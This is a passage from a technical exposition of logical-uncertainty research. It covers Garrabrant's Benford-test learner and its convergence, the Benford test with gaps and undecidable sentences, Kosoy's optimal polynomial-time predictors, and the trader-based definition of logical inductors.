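|F − p| < c · K(Y) · √(log log Q) / √Q.

Rounding moves P away from p by at most 1/N. Since Q is at most N, this is no more than 1/√Q, which in turn is at most K(Z) · K(Y) · √(log log Q) / √Q for programs of any realistic length. Adding the two gaps gives

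|F − P| < (c + K(Z)) · K(Y) · √(log log Q) / √Q.

So the second quantity in the score is below C = c + K(Z). The first quantity, K(Z), is below C as well. Therefore B_N(Z,Y,P) < C for every Y, however large N is. (Both versions of the paper print this last inequality the wrong way round, as B_N(Z,Y,P) > C, but the line after it has the correct sign.)

**Wrong values eventually score above C.** Now set Y = Z, and take any P that differs from p by at least some fixed ε, such as 0.01. A class program X with C bits or more already has a score of at least C, which leaves only finitely many programs to check. There are two cases:

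- X accepts only finitely many sentences in S. Once N is past the last of them, X no longer accepts the new sentence, so the learner does not consider it.
- X accepts infinitely many sentences in S. ZFC settles all of them, and T(N) grows without limit, so Q does too. X is itself a selection rule on S, so F is within c · K(X) · √(log log Q) / √Q of p.

In the second case, the gap between F and P is at least ε minus that amount, and the score is at least

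ε · √Q / (K(Z) · √(log log Q)) − c · K(X) / K(Z).

The first term grows without limit as Q grows, while the second stays below a fixed number because K(X) is below C. So for large enough N, the score is above C for all the remaining programs. (Garrabrant and colleagues write K(Z) where the definition gives K(X). With only finitely many programs X, a larger c covers the difference.)

Once N is large enough for the learner to include Z, some P has a final score below C, because it can use Z against every test. The learner picks the P with the lowest final score, so the chosen P's final score is also below C. It must therefore score below C when Z is the test, which the second part shows is possible only if P is within ε of p. Since ε can be as small as we like, the answers converge to p, which proves the theorem.

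Z only has to be on the list, both as a class and as a test, so the learner never needs to identify it.

### The running time

The learner has four nested loops:

| Loop | Number of passes |
| --- | --- |
| Probabilities P = j/N | N + 1 |
| Test programs Y | at most N |
| Class programs X | at most N |
| Earlier sentences i | at most N |

No program's encoding is the beginning of another's, so there are at most 2^k programs of up to k bits. Since k is at most log N, there are at most N programs, and the innermost steps run at most about N⁴ times. By a 1966 theorem of Hennie and Stearns, each simulation takes at most a constant multiple of T(N) · log T(N) steps, so the total is O(T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N)), as the test requires.

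For N = 1,000,000 there can be up to 524,288 programs of 19 bits or fewer, and the inner loop can run about 2.7 × 10²³ times. Garrabrant and colleagues did not try to make the code efficient. For example, it repeats the whole count for every P, although F and Q do not depend on P. Storing the result of each simulation would reduce the number of simulations from about N⁴ to about N², but each could still take T(N) steps.

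Garrabrant and colleagues say that the algorithm "does not have a practically useful run-time". They aimed to show that a computable method can have the property at all, for a theory as powerful as ZFC.

### How slowly it converges

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but we can derive from the definitions how slow convergence must be on the Benford test. The learner can use a sentence as evidence only after L has settled it in T(N) steps, and the test permits T(N) = 3ᴺ.

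The sentences about 27 and 7,625,597,484,987 are easy to settle, and both are false. The next one concerns 3↑³3, a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Suppose L needed only as many steps as this number has digits. Taking a logarithm removes one storey from the tower, so the number of digits is roughly a tower one storey shorter. For 3ᴺ to be that large, N must be roughly a tower of 7,625,597,484,985 threes. A cleverer method might remove another storey or two, but N would still be too large to write out.

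So for any N that could be written out, the learner has at most two settled Benford sentences, both false. With Q = 2 and F = 0, the second quantity in the score is at most √2/K(Y), which is smaller than the length of any realistic Z. The class of Benford sentences then gives every P from 0 to 1 the same score, K(Z), so it gives no reason to prefer 0.301.

The learner might fall back on a different class. People arrive at 30% by treating 3↑³3 as one more power of 3, so let X accept the sentences about ordinary powers 3^m and about 3↑ⁿ3 for n above 10²⁰. (Including smaller n would stop the count too early.) About 30% of the settled cases are true. But the first digits of ordinary powers are quick to compute, so a test program can accept only the ordinary powers that begin with a 1, along with the same up-arrow sentences. Nearly all the settled cases in this subset are true, which counts heavily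 against using X to support 0.301, so the argument that persuades people fails the learner's own tests.

A larger time bound hardly helps, because each extra arrow in it adds roughly one more sentence to the evidence.

The proof needs far more than a handful of settled cases. If Z has 100 bits, c = 1 and we want an answer within 0.01 of log10(2), the inequality in the second part of the proof requires Q to be about 3.5 trillion. Q must be this large for every class program of up to about 100 bits that accepts the new sentence and infinitely many other Benford sentences, even if it accepts only a very sparse selection of them. Until such a program has enough settled cases, it can support a wrong value of P with no penalty beyond its own length.

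The true value of c for the Benford sentences, if there is one, is also unknown, so nobody can calculate how large N has to be before the answers are good. The proof covers only the limit and doesn't guarantee good answers at any feasible N.

### A later algorithm with explicit bounds

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied a more general problem and did give a convergence rate. The outcomes are random, so the correct probabilities are well defined, and a predictor may have to wait longer and longer to learn whether it was right. Their algorithm, EvOp, chooses among a list of forecasters, which are programs that output predictions and may abstain.

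The long delays make it hard to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. In one example, forecasters predict the first flip of a fair coin once, the second flip ten times, the third a hundred times and so on. They learn the result of each flip only after making all their predictions about it. The best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 each time. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has an error of 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The latest flip accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions so far, so whenever it comes up heads, the gambler's total error falls below that of the correct forecaster. The chance of this stays at one half however many flips there have been.

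EvOp avoids the problem by comparing two forecasters only on selected predictions, and it waits for the result of each one before selecting another. The gambler then gets one trial per flip instead of thousands. EvOp gives each forecaster a score based on its worst comparison with any rival, adjusted for their positions on the list, and follows the forecaster with the lowest score.

The proof has the same structure as the one for the Benford learner. An optimal forecaster's score stays bounded, while the score goes to infinity for any forecaster whose predictions keep differing from the optimal forecaster's by more than a fixed amount.

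The drawback is that EvOp discards most of its data. In the coin example, 1,111,111 predictions contain only seven separate flips. For a finite list of forecasters that always answer and keep disagreeing, the bound on the convergence time comes from applying the delay function repeatedly. The number of applications grows with the logarithm of the certainty required. If the result of prediction n arrives at time 10ⁿ and the forecasters disagree at every step, the first three applications give 10, then 10¹⁰, then a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling these bounds "weak" is "an understatement".

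## When some of the sentences are undecidable

The Benford learner stops counting a class at the first sentence it can't settle, so that sentences with short proofs don't bias the result. But under this rule, a single undecidable sentence stops the count permanently.

### Stopping or skipping

Suppose half the sentences in a class are true. The n-th sentence takes 2ⁿ steps to prove if it is true, but 4ⁿ steps to disprove if it is false. With 2^100 steps for each sentence, the learner can settle the true sentences among the first 100 and the false ones among the first 50. If it skipped the others, it would count about 50 true sentences and 25 false ones, and would estimate that 2/3 of the sentences are true instead of 1/2. More time wouldn't help, because the learner could always prove true sentences twice as far down the list as it could disprove false ones.

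Under the stopping rule, the learner counts the first 50 sentences and then continues until the next false one. This adds one true sentence on average, and the effect shrinks as the count grows.

Every sentence in this example is decidable, so an unsettled sentence only delays the count. But the class of all sentences includes the continuum hypothesis, which is undecidable, so the count for that class never gets past that sentence, however large N becomes.

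If a class contains one undecidable sentence, a slightly longer program can list it as an exception and accept the others. The learner's theorem then applies to the rest of the class. The same works for any finite number of exceptions.

Classes in which undecidable sentences keep appearing unpredictably are the serious problem. If a third of the sentences are undecidable, the learner counts only two on average before it reaches an undecidable one and stops for good. No program can store a list of infinitely many undecidable sentences, and by assumption no fast program can recognise them.

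Since the generalized Benford test covers only decidable sentences, a predictor can pass it while giving undecidable ones any probabilities at all.

### Coherent probabilities

Earlier proposals, which let a program revise its probabilities forever, were mostly about undecidable sentences, since the others easily reach their correct final values. The usual demand was that the final probabilities should be coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues call a function P from sentences to probabilities coherent if:

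- P(φ) = 1 for every provable φ
- P(φ) = 0 for every disprovable φ
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all φ and ψ

Equivalent sentences must also have equal probabilities, a requirement that *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* mentions and the three conditions take for granted.

The continuum hypothesis (CH) may have any probability under this definition, but the choice constrains other probabilities. If P(CH) = 0.4, then P(not CH) must be 0.6. The generalized continuum hypothesis is also undecidable and implies CH, so its probability can be at most 0.4. If it has probability 0.1, then "CH is true but the generalized version is false" must have probability 0.3.

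Every coherent P corresponds to a way of choosing a complete extension of ZFC at random. A complete extension adds an answer to every undecidable question without creating a contradiction. P(φ) is the probability that φ is true in the chosen extension, so if P(CH) = 0.4, CH is true in it 40% of the time.

### Two open questions

The predictors in the Benford test answer each sentence only once, so their answers to a single sentence can't converge over time. Garrabrant and colleagues instead define convergence using repeated double negations, which also supplied the simplest irreducible patterns. A predictor "converges" to a number on ψ if its answers to ψ, "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on approach that number.

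Garrabrant and colleagues end their 2015 paper with two questions:

- Can a predictor pass the generalized Benford test and also converge on every sentence ψ?
- Can it do so in such a way that the numbers it converges to are coherent?

If a learner passes the generalized test, the probabilities it assigns converge to 1 for provable sentences and to 0 for disprovable ones. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is not clear whether their own learner's probabilities converge at all for undecidable sentences.

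Any program that accepts infinitely many members of an undecidable chain accepts undecidable sentences, so the stopping rule eventually ends the count for its class. If one program accepts every second member and its few settled cases favour 0.4, while another accepts the remaining members and its cases favour 0.7, the answers could alternate forever.

### Why the two demands are hard to combine

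Each demand can be met separately. The Benford learner passes the generalized test, and according to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Abram Demski proposed a suitable coherent P in 2012. Demski's method draws random sentences and adds each one to the axioms if it is consistent with those already there. His P is "computably approximable", meaning that some quick predictor converges to P(ψ) on every ψ.

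The two demands also never conflict over a particular sentence. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* points out that the irreducible patterns contain only decidable sentences, while the additional demand of convergence to P(ψ) applies only to undecidable ones. If a program could tell the two kinds apart, it could use the Benford learner for decidable sentences and the approximation to Demski's P for undecidable ones, and the answer to both questions would be yes.

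No program can tell the decidable sentences from the undecidable ones, because such a program would solve the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program ever stops. Consider the sentence "program P eventually stops". If P does stop, ZFC can prove the sentence by working through the run step by step. So if the sentence is undecidable, P never stops. If it is decidable, a search through all proofs will eventually find a proof or a disproof, which tells us whether P stops (assuming that ZFC proves no false sentences of this kind). We could therefore determine whether any program stops, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

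If a predictor treats each sentence as undecidable until it finds a proof or disproof, it will give Demski's probabilities to the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3, because it has to judge them long before it can settle them. Those probabilities need not approach log10(2). If it instead treats every unsettled sentence as decidable, it will use the Benford learner for CH, and its answers might not converge.

The two lines of work were still separate in April 2016. By then MIRI had a stronger version of the coherence demand, called inductive coherence, which also covers related sentences that a predictor has not yet settled. For example, the claims "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" exclude each other, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1 even before anyone can run the program. MIRI had an algorithm that learns such logical relations and another that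 learns frequencies, but found the two "quite difficult to reconcile". (Logical inductors, which MIRI announced that September, do have coherent probabilities in the limit.)

### The Benford test with gaps

By the end of 2015, Garrabrant had proposed a different way to include undecidable sentences in the test. In *Benford Test with Gaps*, he considers quickly recognizable sets of sentences that look, within the predictor's time limit, like the results of a random draw in which each sentence is true with probability p, false with probability q, and undecidable with probability 1 − p − q. He calls such a set a (p,q)-irreducible pattern.

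Garrabrant leaves the exact definition open on purpose. He requires only that the set would almost surely qualify if the three outcomes were random with these probabilities.

A predictor passes the Benford test with gaps if, on every (p,q)-irreducible pattern, the distance between its answers and the interval [p, 1−q] goes to 0. The answers may move around inside the interval forever without converging.

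The lower end, p, is the share of sentences that ZFC proves, and the upper end, 1 − q, is the share that it doesn't disprove. A complete extension of ZFC could make all, some or none of the undecidable sentences true, so the share of true sentences could be anywhere from p to 1 − q.

The table shows the interval for some examples, assuming that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 behave like random draws. The last column is the share of true sentences among the decidable ones.

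| Sentences | True (p) | False (q) | Undecidable | Interval | p/(p+q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1 | 0.301 | 0.699 | 0 | 0.301 only | 0.301 |
| 3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1, and CH is true | 0 | 0.699 | 0.301 | 0 to 0.301 | 0 |
| Equal thirds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 |
| CH with more and more double negations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 | none |

When none of the sentences are undecidable, the interval is the single value p, as in the generalized Benford test. When all the sentences are undecidable, every answer is acceptable.

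### Why not a single value?

The interval seems like a weak requirement. Garrabrant discusses the alternative of requiring convergence to p/(p+q), which is tempting because we can check predictions only on decidable sentences, and p/(p+q) is the best constant prediction for those.

The second row of the table shows a drawback of this value. ZFC can refute the combined sentence if 3↑ⁿ3 does not begin with a 1; otherwise the sentence is equivalent to CH and therefore undecidable. So none of these sentences is provable, and p/(p+q) is 0. The same is true of "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1, and CH is false". But the two probabilities should add up to 0.301, the probability that 3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1. The interval allows sensible answers such as 0.12 and 0.181.

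Garrabrant himself objects that no predictor can meet the stronger demand. His proof starts with a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, each of which is true, false or undecidable with probability 1/3. A predictor M that meets the demand must converge to 1/2 on almost every such sequence. M must still do so if we make finitely many of the undecidable sentences true, since that doesn't change the long-run shares of true, false and undecidable sentences.

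Garrabrant then replaces each φₙ with the sentence "φₙ, or M outputs a probability less than 3/5 at least n times". These outputs are M's answers to the new sentences, so the sequence is partly about the probabilities M will assign to it. The added clause is meant to make an undecidable sentence true if M gives enough low answers. If M doesn't, Garrabrant assumes that the sentence stays undecidable.

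**M gives low answers only finitely often.** Suppose that M answers below 3/5 exactly 12 times. The clause is then true for the first 12 sentences and false for all later ones. At most 12 undecidable sentences become true, so the long-run shares are still one third each, and M must converge to 1/2. But 1/2 is less than 3/5, so M gives low answers infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it gives only 12.

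**If M gives low answers infinitely often**, the clause is true for every n, since the number of low answers eventually reaches n. Running M until it has given n low answers proves the clause, so every sentence that would otherwise be undecidable is provable. Two thirds of the sentences are then true and one third are false, so M must converge to 2/3. But then only finitely many of its answers can be below 3/5, which is again a contradiction.

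The proof works because 3/5 lies between 1/2 and 2/3, and any other number between them would do as well.

Its wording needs a small repair, because the added clause also affects the false sentences. When the clause is true, it makes them true as well. When it is false, ZFC may be unable to prove that it is false, so a false φₙ could turn into an undecidable sentence. We can avoid both problems by using two hard but decidable sentences aₙ and bₙ for each n, and replacing φₙ with:

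aₙ, or else (bₙ and (CH or the clause about M)).

Suppose aₙ is true a third of the time, and bₙ is true in half of the other cases. Then a third of the new sentences are true and a third are false, whatever M does. The remaining third depend on "CH or the clause about M", which is true if the clause is true and undecidable otherwise. All the sentences have the same form, so M can't recognise the undecidable ones by their wording.

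Replacing 1/2 with another single value does not help. For the sequence of equal thirds, any target below 2/3 fails in the same way if we set the threshold between the target and 2/3. A target of 2/3 or more fails if we reverse the construction, so that the undecidable sentences become false when M gives enough answers above 1/2. If M gave infinitely many such answers, only a third of the sentences would be true, and M would have to converge to 1/3.

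The interval avoids the contradiction because a predictor can answer 2/3 to every sentence in Garrabrant's sequence. It then never gives a low answer, so the clause is always false and a third of the sentences stay undecidable. The answer is allowed because the interval runs from 1/3 to 2/3 and includes its upper endpoint.

### No known algorithm

When Garrabrant proposed the Benford test with gaps, he did not know of any algorithm that passes it. The impossibility proof doesn't rule one out, but the Benford learner's method is no longer enough, because undecidable sentences stop its counts.

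Counting a sentence as undecidable if it is still unsettled after some deadline would bring back the bias that the stopping rule prevents. In the example where proofs take 2ⁿ steps and disproofs take 4ⁿ, a predictor with a deadline of 3ⁿ steps would classify every false sentence as undecidable. It would then arrive at the interval from 1/2 to 1, when the only right answer is 1/2. A longer deadline would fix this example, but no computable deadline is long enough for all decidable sentences, since a program could use such a deadline to recognise the undecidable ones.

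Garrabrant wanted such an algorithm because the stopping rule seemed to interfere with coherence. The combined sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 and CH illustrate the problem. Whether the second part is "CH is true" or "CH is false", the learner counts refuted sentences until it reaches the first 3↑ⁿ3 that begins with a 1, where it stops permanently. The few sentences it has counted are all false in both classes, so they don't indicate that the two probabilities should add up to 0.301.

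## Optimal polynomial-time predictors

Undecidable sentences can block the Benford learner because it judges sentences of set theory. Vanessa Kosoy instead used strings of 0s and 1s as the questions, without involving proofs. In *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test* (2015), she proved that the best efficient predictors for such questions pass a version of the Benford test. Her version is based on a predictor's average error over many questions of the same size, while Garrabrant's is based on the limit of its answers along one sequence.

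*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) introduces the theory with a bet. A friend sees the licence plate 7614829, claims it is composite and offers you odds of 10 to 1. About 6% of numbers this size are prime. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance that it is prime by a factor of 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to roughly 22%. The bet is worth taking at those odds, although you would lose it because the number is 271 × 28,099.

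Anyone can settle this bet in a known amount of time. Kosoy and Appel doubt that a claim such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability in the same sense, because nobody knows how long a bet on it would take to settle. They have stronger doubts about the continuum hypothesis. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) nevertheless presents their theory as a framework for logical uncertainty.

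### Questions, hints and negligible errors

A "distributional estimation problem" has two parts:

- a function f that gives the right answer f(x) to each question x, as a number from 0 to 1 (for a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no)
- for each size k, a probability distribution that fixes how often each question comes up

In the simplest case, the questions of size k are all the strings of k bits, and each is equally likely. For k = 100, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings.

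A predictor is a program that may flip coins. It receives the question x, the size k and a second number j, which measures the available computing time. Its running time must be polynomial in k and j, meaning it stays below some fixed formula such as k³ + j².

The predictor also receives a short hint, which complexity theorists call advice. The hint may depend on k and j but not on x, so all questions of the same size share it. The hint need not be computable, but its length may grow at most in proportion to log k + log j. For k = j = 1,000 these logarithms add up to about 20, so a hint might have 20 bits, or 200 with a larger constant, which is far too few to list the answers to 2^1000 questions.

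The predictor's error is the average of (P(x) − f(x))² over the questions of size k and the coin flips. To compare errors, Kosoy fixes an "error space", the set of functions of k and j that count as negligible. The sum of two negligible functions must be negligible, and any function smaller than a negligible one must be negligible too. For functions of k alone, a common choice is the set of functions that shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on for every power. Under this choice, 2^(−k) is negligible but 1/k⁵ is not.

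A predictor P is optimal if every efficient rival Q, with its own short hints, satisfies

error of P ≤ error of Q + a negligible function.

An optimal predictor may have a large error, as long as no efficient program does noticeably better. On the licence plates, it would have almost no error, because programs can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time.

Kosoy and Appel use cryptography to construct a problem on which large errors are unavoidable. Let g be a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given g(x) and a random string y, the problem is to decide whether the number of places where x and y both have a 1 is odd. Anyone who knows x can answer immediately. Without x, no efficient program does noticeably better than random guessing, so the constant 1/2 is an optimal predictor. This depends on the existence of suitable one-way functions, which nobody has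 proved.

### Irreducibility on average

Kosoy calls a problem irreducible with expectation α if, for every efficient yes/no program A, the average of

(f(x) − α) · A(x)

is negligible. Here A(x) is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so A acts as a selection rule. The average equals the share of questions that A selects, multiplied by the gap between α and the average of f on those questions. For example, let α = 0.3, and suppose A selects 10% of the questions, half of which have the answer yes. The average is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If it stays at 0.02 for every size, the problem is not irreducible with expectation 0.3.

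Kosoy's Theorem 1 is that a problem is irreducible with expectation α exactly when the constant α is an optimal predictor. (The constant predictor outputs α rounded more and more finely as k and j grow, so α can be irrational.)

The example contains one half of the proof. A rival predictor can answer 0.5 on the questions that A selects and 0.3 on the others. Its average squared error on the selected questions is 0.25, compared with 0.29 for the constant, so its overall error is lower by 0.004. So if some A violates irreducibility, the constant is not optimal.

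For the other half, suppose that no A violates irreducibility, and let Q be any efficient rival. For every question,

(α − f)² = (Q − f)² − (Q − α)² + 2(Q − α)(f − α).

Since (Q − α)² is never negative, the constant's error exceeds the rival's by at most the average of 2(Q − α)(f − α). It remains to show that this average is negligible.

Irreducibility covers only programs that answer 0 or 1, but Q can give fractional answers such as 0.7, so Kosoy uses thresholds. For each t between 0 and 1, let A_t be the program that answers 1 if Q(x) is at least t and 0 otherwise. When Q(x) = 0.7, A_t answers 1 for 70% of the thresholds, so Q(x) is the average of A_t(x) over all t. Each A_t is an efficient program that answers 0 or 1, so the average of (f − α) · A_t is negligible. Averaging over t shows that the average of (f − α) · Q is negligible too. The remaining term, (f − α) · α, also has a negligible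 average, because irreducibility applies to the program that always answers 1.

The argument needs one bound that works for all thresholds at once. To get it, we can put the worst threshold, rounded to a few digits, in the hint for each k and j. A program that reads this threshold from its hint is itself an efficient yes/no program, so even the worst case is negligible.

Corollary 1 extends the result from the constant to every optimal predictor P by showing that the average of (P − α)² is negligible. This follows from putting P in place of Q in the formula above, because the errors of P and the constant differ by a negligible amount. If the average is 0.000001, for instance, P can differ from α by more than 0.01 on at most 1% of the questions.

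### From Garrabrant's definition to Kosoy's

To connect her result with Garrabrant's test, Kosoy adapted his definition of an irreducible pattern. She kept the inequality with √(log log m)/√m and listed three changes:

- **Any function.** The values of f can be any numbers from 0 to 1, whereas Garrabrant's truth values record which sentences ZFC proves.
- **A family of time bounds.** The inequality must hold for selection rules that run within t steps, t² steps, t³ steps and so on, although the constant c may be different for each.
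- **Coin flips.** Selection rules may be random, so m becomes the expected number of selected strings.

Another difference, which I think matters more, is that Garrabrant's pattern is a set of sentences that can be extremely sparse, while Kosoy's adapted pattern covers all strings.

By Theorem 2, every function that satisfies the adapted definition is also irreducible on average when all strings of length k are equally likely. To see why, suppose A selects a share s of the 2^k strings, so that m = s · 2^k. The adapted inequality limits the gap between α and the average of f on the selected strings to a multiple of √(log log m)/√(s · 2^k). Multiplying the gap by s gives the average of (f − α) · A over all 2^k strings, so this average is at most a multiple of √(log log m)/2^(k/2). At k = 100, the denominator is about 10¹⁵. The multiple includes the length of the selection rule, but that length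 grows only like log k + log j, even with a hint built in.

The converse is false. A counterexample is a function that satisfies the adapted definition with α = 0.3, modified to equal 1 on every string whose first half is all zeros. For k = 100 this affects about one string in 10¹⁵, too few to matter in an average over all strings, so the function remains irreducible on average. But the function always equals 1 on these strings, so a selection rule that picks only them violates the adapted inequality. Ko's version of von Mises's idea had the same weakness with rare positions.

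### Averages over questions and over time

A predictor can therefore pass Kosoy's version and still give bad answers to a small share of the questions of each size. It can also give bad answers at some values of j.

Her final corollary uses an error space that also averages over j, on a scale where each squaring of j has the same weight. The step from 100 to 10,000 counts as much as the step from 10,000 to 100 million. The range of j grows with k, so any one squaring eventually has almost no weight. A predictor could therefore answer every question wrongly when j is between a million and a trillion and still be optimal. A month later, in *Improved error space for universal optimal predictor schemes*, Kosoy (2015) constructed a smaller error space with similar existence theorems.

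The corollary also requires patterns that stay irreducible even against programs with more than polynomial time. According to *predictor schemes with logarithmic advice*, the post on which the Benford result builds, a problem counts as solved in this error space if a program can solve it in "quasi-polynomial" time, such as k^(log k) steps, which is about 10³⁰ steps for k = 1,000. The selection rules in the adapted definition must therefore have even more time than that. Otherwise, an optimal predictor might answer 0 or 1 on a supposedly irreducible pattern.

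| | Garrabrant's generalized test | Kosoy's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | sentences that ZFC proves or disproves | strings, with any function as the answer |
| Selection rules | fixed programs | programs with a new short hint for each size |
| Rare selections | count in full | count in proportion to their share |
| Passing | answers converge to p along the pattern | the average of (P − α)² is negligible |

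### When optimal predictors exist

If hints are allowed, every distributional estimation problem has an optimal predictor in this error space. The hint is the best program of at most log j bits for questions of size k (up to 19 bits when j = 1,000,000), and the predictor runs it for j steps. *Optimal predictor schemes*, which has an earlier version of the theorem, calls this definition "rather trivial". The difficult part was finding an error space in which such a predictor counts as optimal and still behaves like a probability.

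The same post applies the theorem to logical uncertainty. If f(x) is 1 for provable sentences and 0 for all others, including undecidable ones, an optimal predictor exists. But finding the best program for each size requires knowing which sentences are provable, and no algorithm can decide that in general. The theorem doesn't provide a way to obtain the hints.

Some problems need no hints, because a program can quickly generate random questions together with their answers. Kosoy and Appel compare this to an exam in which the examiner knows the answers but the student cannot easily find them. The one-way function gives such a problem, since the examiner can choose x and y first and then compute both g(x) and the answer. The 2015 algorithm for these problems does the following:

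1. It goes through the first j programs.
2. It tests each program on j · k practice questions, allowing j steps per question.
3. It picks the program with the lowest average squared error.
4. It runs that program on the real question.

For k = 100 and j = 1,000, the tests take at most about 10¹¹ steps, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. This algorithm trains on questions as hard as the one it must answer, whereas the Benford learner must wait until it can settle earlier, easier sentences.

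Optimal predictors also follow many of the rules of probability, up to small errors. Kosoy and Appel prove that they are well calibrated on large enough groups of questions. If an optimal predictor assigns a probability between 0.29 and 0.31 to a tenth of all questions, the share of those questions whose answer is yes is close to that range. If two properties exclude each other, such as "begins with a 1" and "begins with a 2", adding their optimal predictors gives an optimal predictor for "begins with a 1 or a 2".

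### Does this cover 3↑ⁿ3?

The most direct way to state the Benford test in Kosoy's terms is to set k = n and ask a single question of each size, "does 3↑ⁿ3 begin with a 1?" The theorem then gives the wrong kind of result, because a one-bit hint can contain the correct answer for each n. A rival predictor with these hints makes no errors, so an optimal predictor must also approach the correct answers, 0 and 1, and therefore fails the original Benford test. The problem is also not irreducible, because a yes/no program can use the same hints to select exactly the true sentences.

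A selection rule in Garrabrant's definition can store only finitely many answers, but Kosoy's programs get a new hint for every size, and in this case the hints amount to an infinite list of answers.

Kosoy and Appel prove that a predictor that is optimal among programs without hints remains optimal against rivals whose hints have a fixed maximum length. Here, a one-bit hint is enough to give a rival the correct digits, so an optimal predictor without hints would have to find them by itself. If no fast program can do that, no such predictor exists. They use this argument to show that some problems have no optimal predictor without hints.

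The theorem becomes more useful when each size contains many values of n. Let the question x be the number n written with k binary digits. For k = 100 there are about 10³⁰ values of n, too many for a short hint to store the answers. If this problem is irreducible with expectation log10(2), every optimal predictor gives answers close to 0.301 for most n of each length. Whether it is irreducible depends on versions of the frequency and no-shortcut assumptions, which are unproved here too.

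If the problem is irreducible, the constant 0.301 is optimal, so hard-coding it carries no penalty under the theorem. An algorithm that had to learn the value from examples would need a fast way to generate numbers n together with the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3, and nobody has one.

A single predictor for all strings comes closer to the generalized test. Suppose the strings encode sentences, and each sentence about 3↑ⁿ3 consists of 200 bits of fixed text followed by n in binary. These sentences make up a share of 2^(−200) of the strings of each length. Kosoy and Appel show that an optimal predictor, given long enough hints, remains optimal on any subset of the questions that an efficient program can recognise, although its excess error may grow by a factor of one over the subset's share. Here that factor is about 10⁶⁰ for every k, so a negligible error stays negligible. The predictor must therefore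 approach 0.301 on most of these sentences, and the appropriate value on any other irreducible family with a fixed share, so it cannot use one constant for all of them.

Even so, "most" allows a predictor that fails Garrabrant's test. It could output 0.9 when n is a power of 2 and 0.301 otherwise. Only one number with exactly k binary digits is a power of 2, so these mistakes have a negligible effect on the average. But they recur forever, so the outputs along the sequence 3↑ⁿ3 never converge.

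## Logical inductors

In a betting market, a trader can profit from pricing mistakes that recur only when n is a power of 2. Suppose a share of the sentence "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1" pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If shares cost 90 cents whenever n is a power of 2, and about 30% of those sentences are true, a trader can sell shares at those values of n and make an average of about 60 cents on each.

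In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) define a logical inductor as a system of prices for mathematical sentences that no efficient trading program can exploit. They prove that a computable one exists and that its prices approach the right frequencies on sequences that look random.

### Prices, theorems and traders

Each day the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. The predictors in the Benford test answer each question once, but prices can change daily. The price of "3↑³3 begins with a 1" might stay near 30 cents for an extremely long time before it goes to $0 or $1.

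A slow theorem prover settles the bets. For example, by day n it may have listed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

Each trader is a program that, on day n, writes its orders in time polynomial in n. The orders specify how many shares to buy or sell depending on the prices up to that day, and they must vary continuously with those prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, and it would profit whatever the market did. A continuous order that changes from buying to selling must be zero at some price in between, and the market can set that price.

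A share needs a value before its sentence is proved or disproved, so the definition considers every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses under these assignments never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains grow without limit.

For example, suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader never risks more than $50. From then on, every share is worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day forever.

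Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by combining more and more traders into one, with limits on how much each can lose. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount.

### The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies

Let θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … be decidable sentences such that a program can write down θₙ in time polynomial in n. A weighting gives each θₙ a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. If every weight is 0 or 1, the weighting selects some of the sentences. Like a trader's orders, the weights must be quick to compute and may depend continuously on the prices.

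Let tₙ be 1 if θₙ is provable and 0 if it is not. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + ... + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₙ) → p.

The theorem is that the price of θₙ on day n then converges to p.

Suppose instead that the price repeatedly falls below p − ε, which is 26.1 cents when p = 0.301 and ε = 0.04. A trader can buy shares on those days. Its purchases form one of the weightings in the definition, so about 30.1% of its shares turn out to be worth $1, and it makes an average of at least about 4 cents per share. If the price repeatedly rises above p + ε, a trader can profit in the same way by selling shares.

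To make the orders continuous, the trader places a full order at 26.1 cents or below, gradually reduces it as the price rises, and buys nothing at 28.1 cents or above. Each share then costs at most 28.1 cents, which leaves an average profit of at least 2 cents per share.

### Limiting the open bets

This trader can still fail to exploit the market if the bets settle slowly. Suppose θₙ takes 2ⁿ days to settle, and the price is always 26 cents. By day 1,000, only nine sentences have settled. A trader that has bought a share every day holds 991 open shares, and would lose about $258 if all the unsettled sentences were false. By day 1,000,000, it holds nearly a million open shares, and the possible loss is about $260,000. Because the possible loss keeps growing, the trader does not meet the definition of exploitation, however good its bets are.

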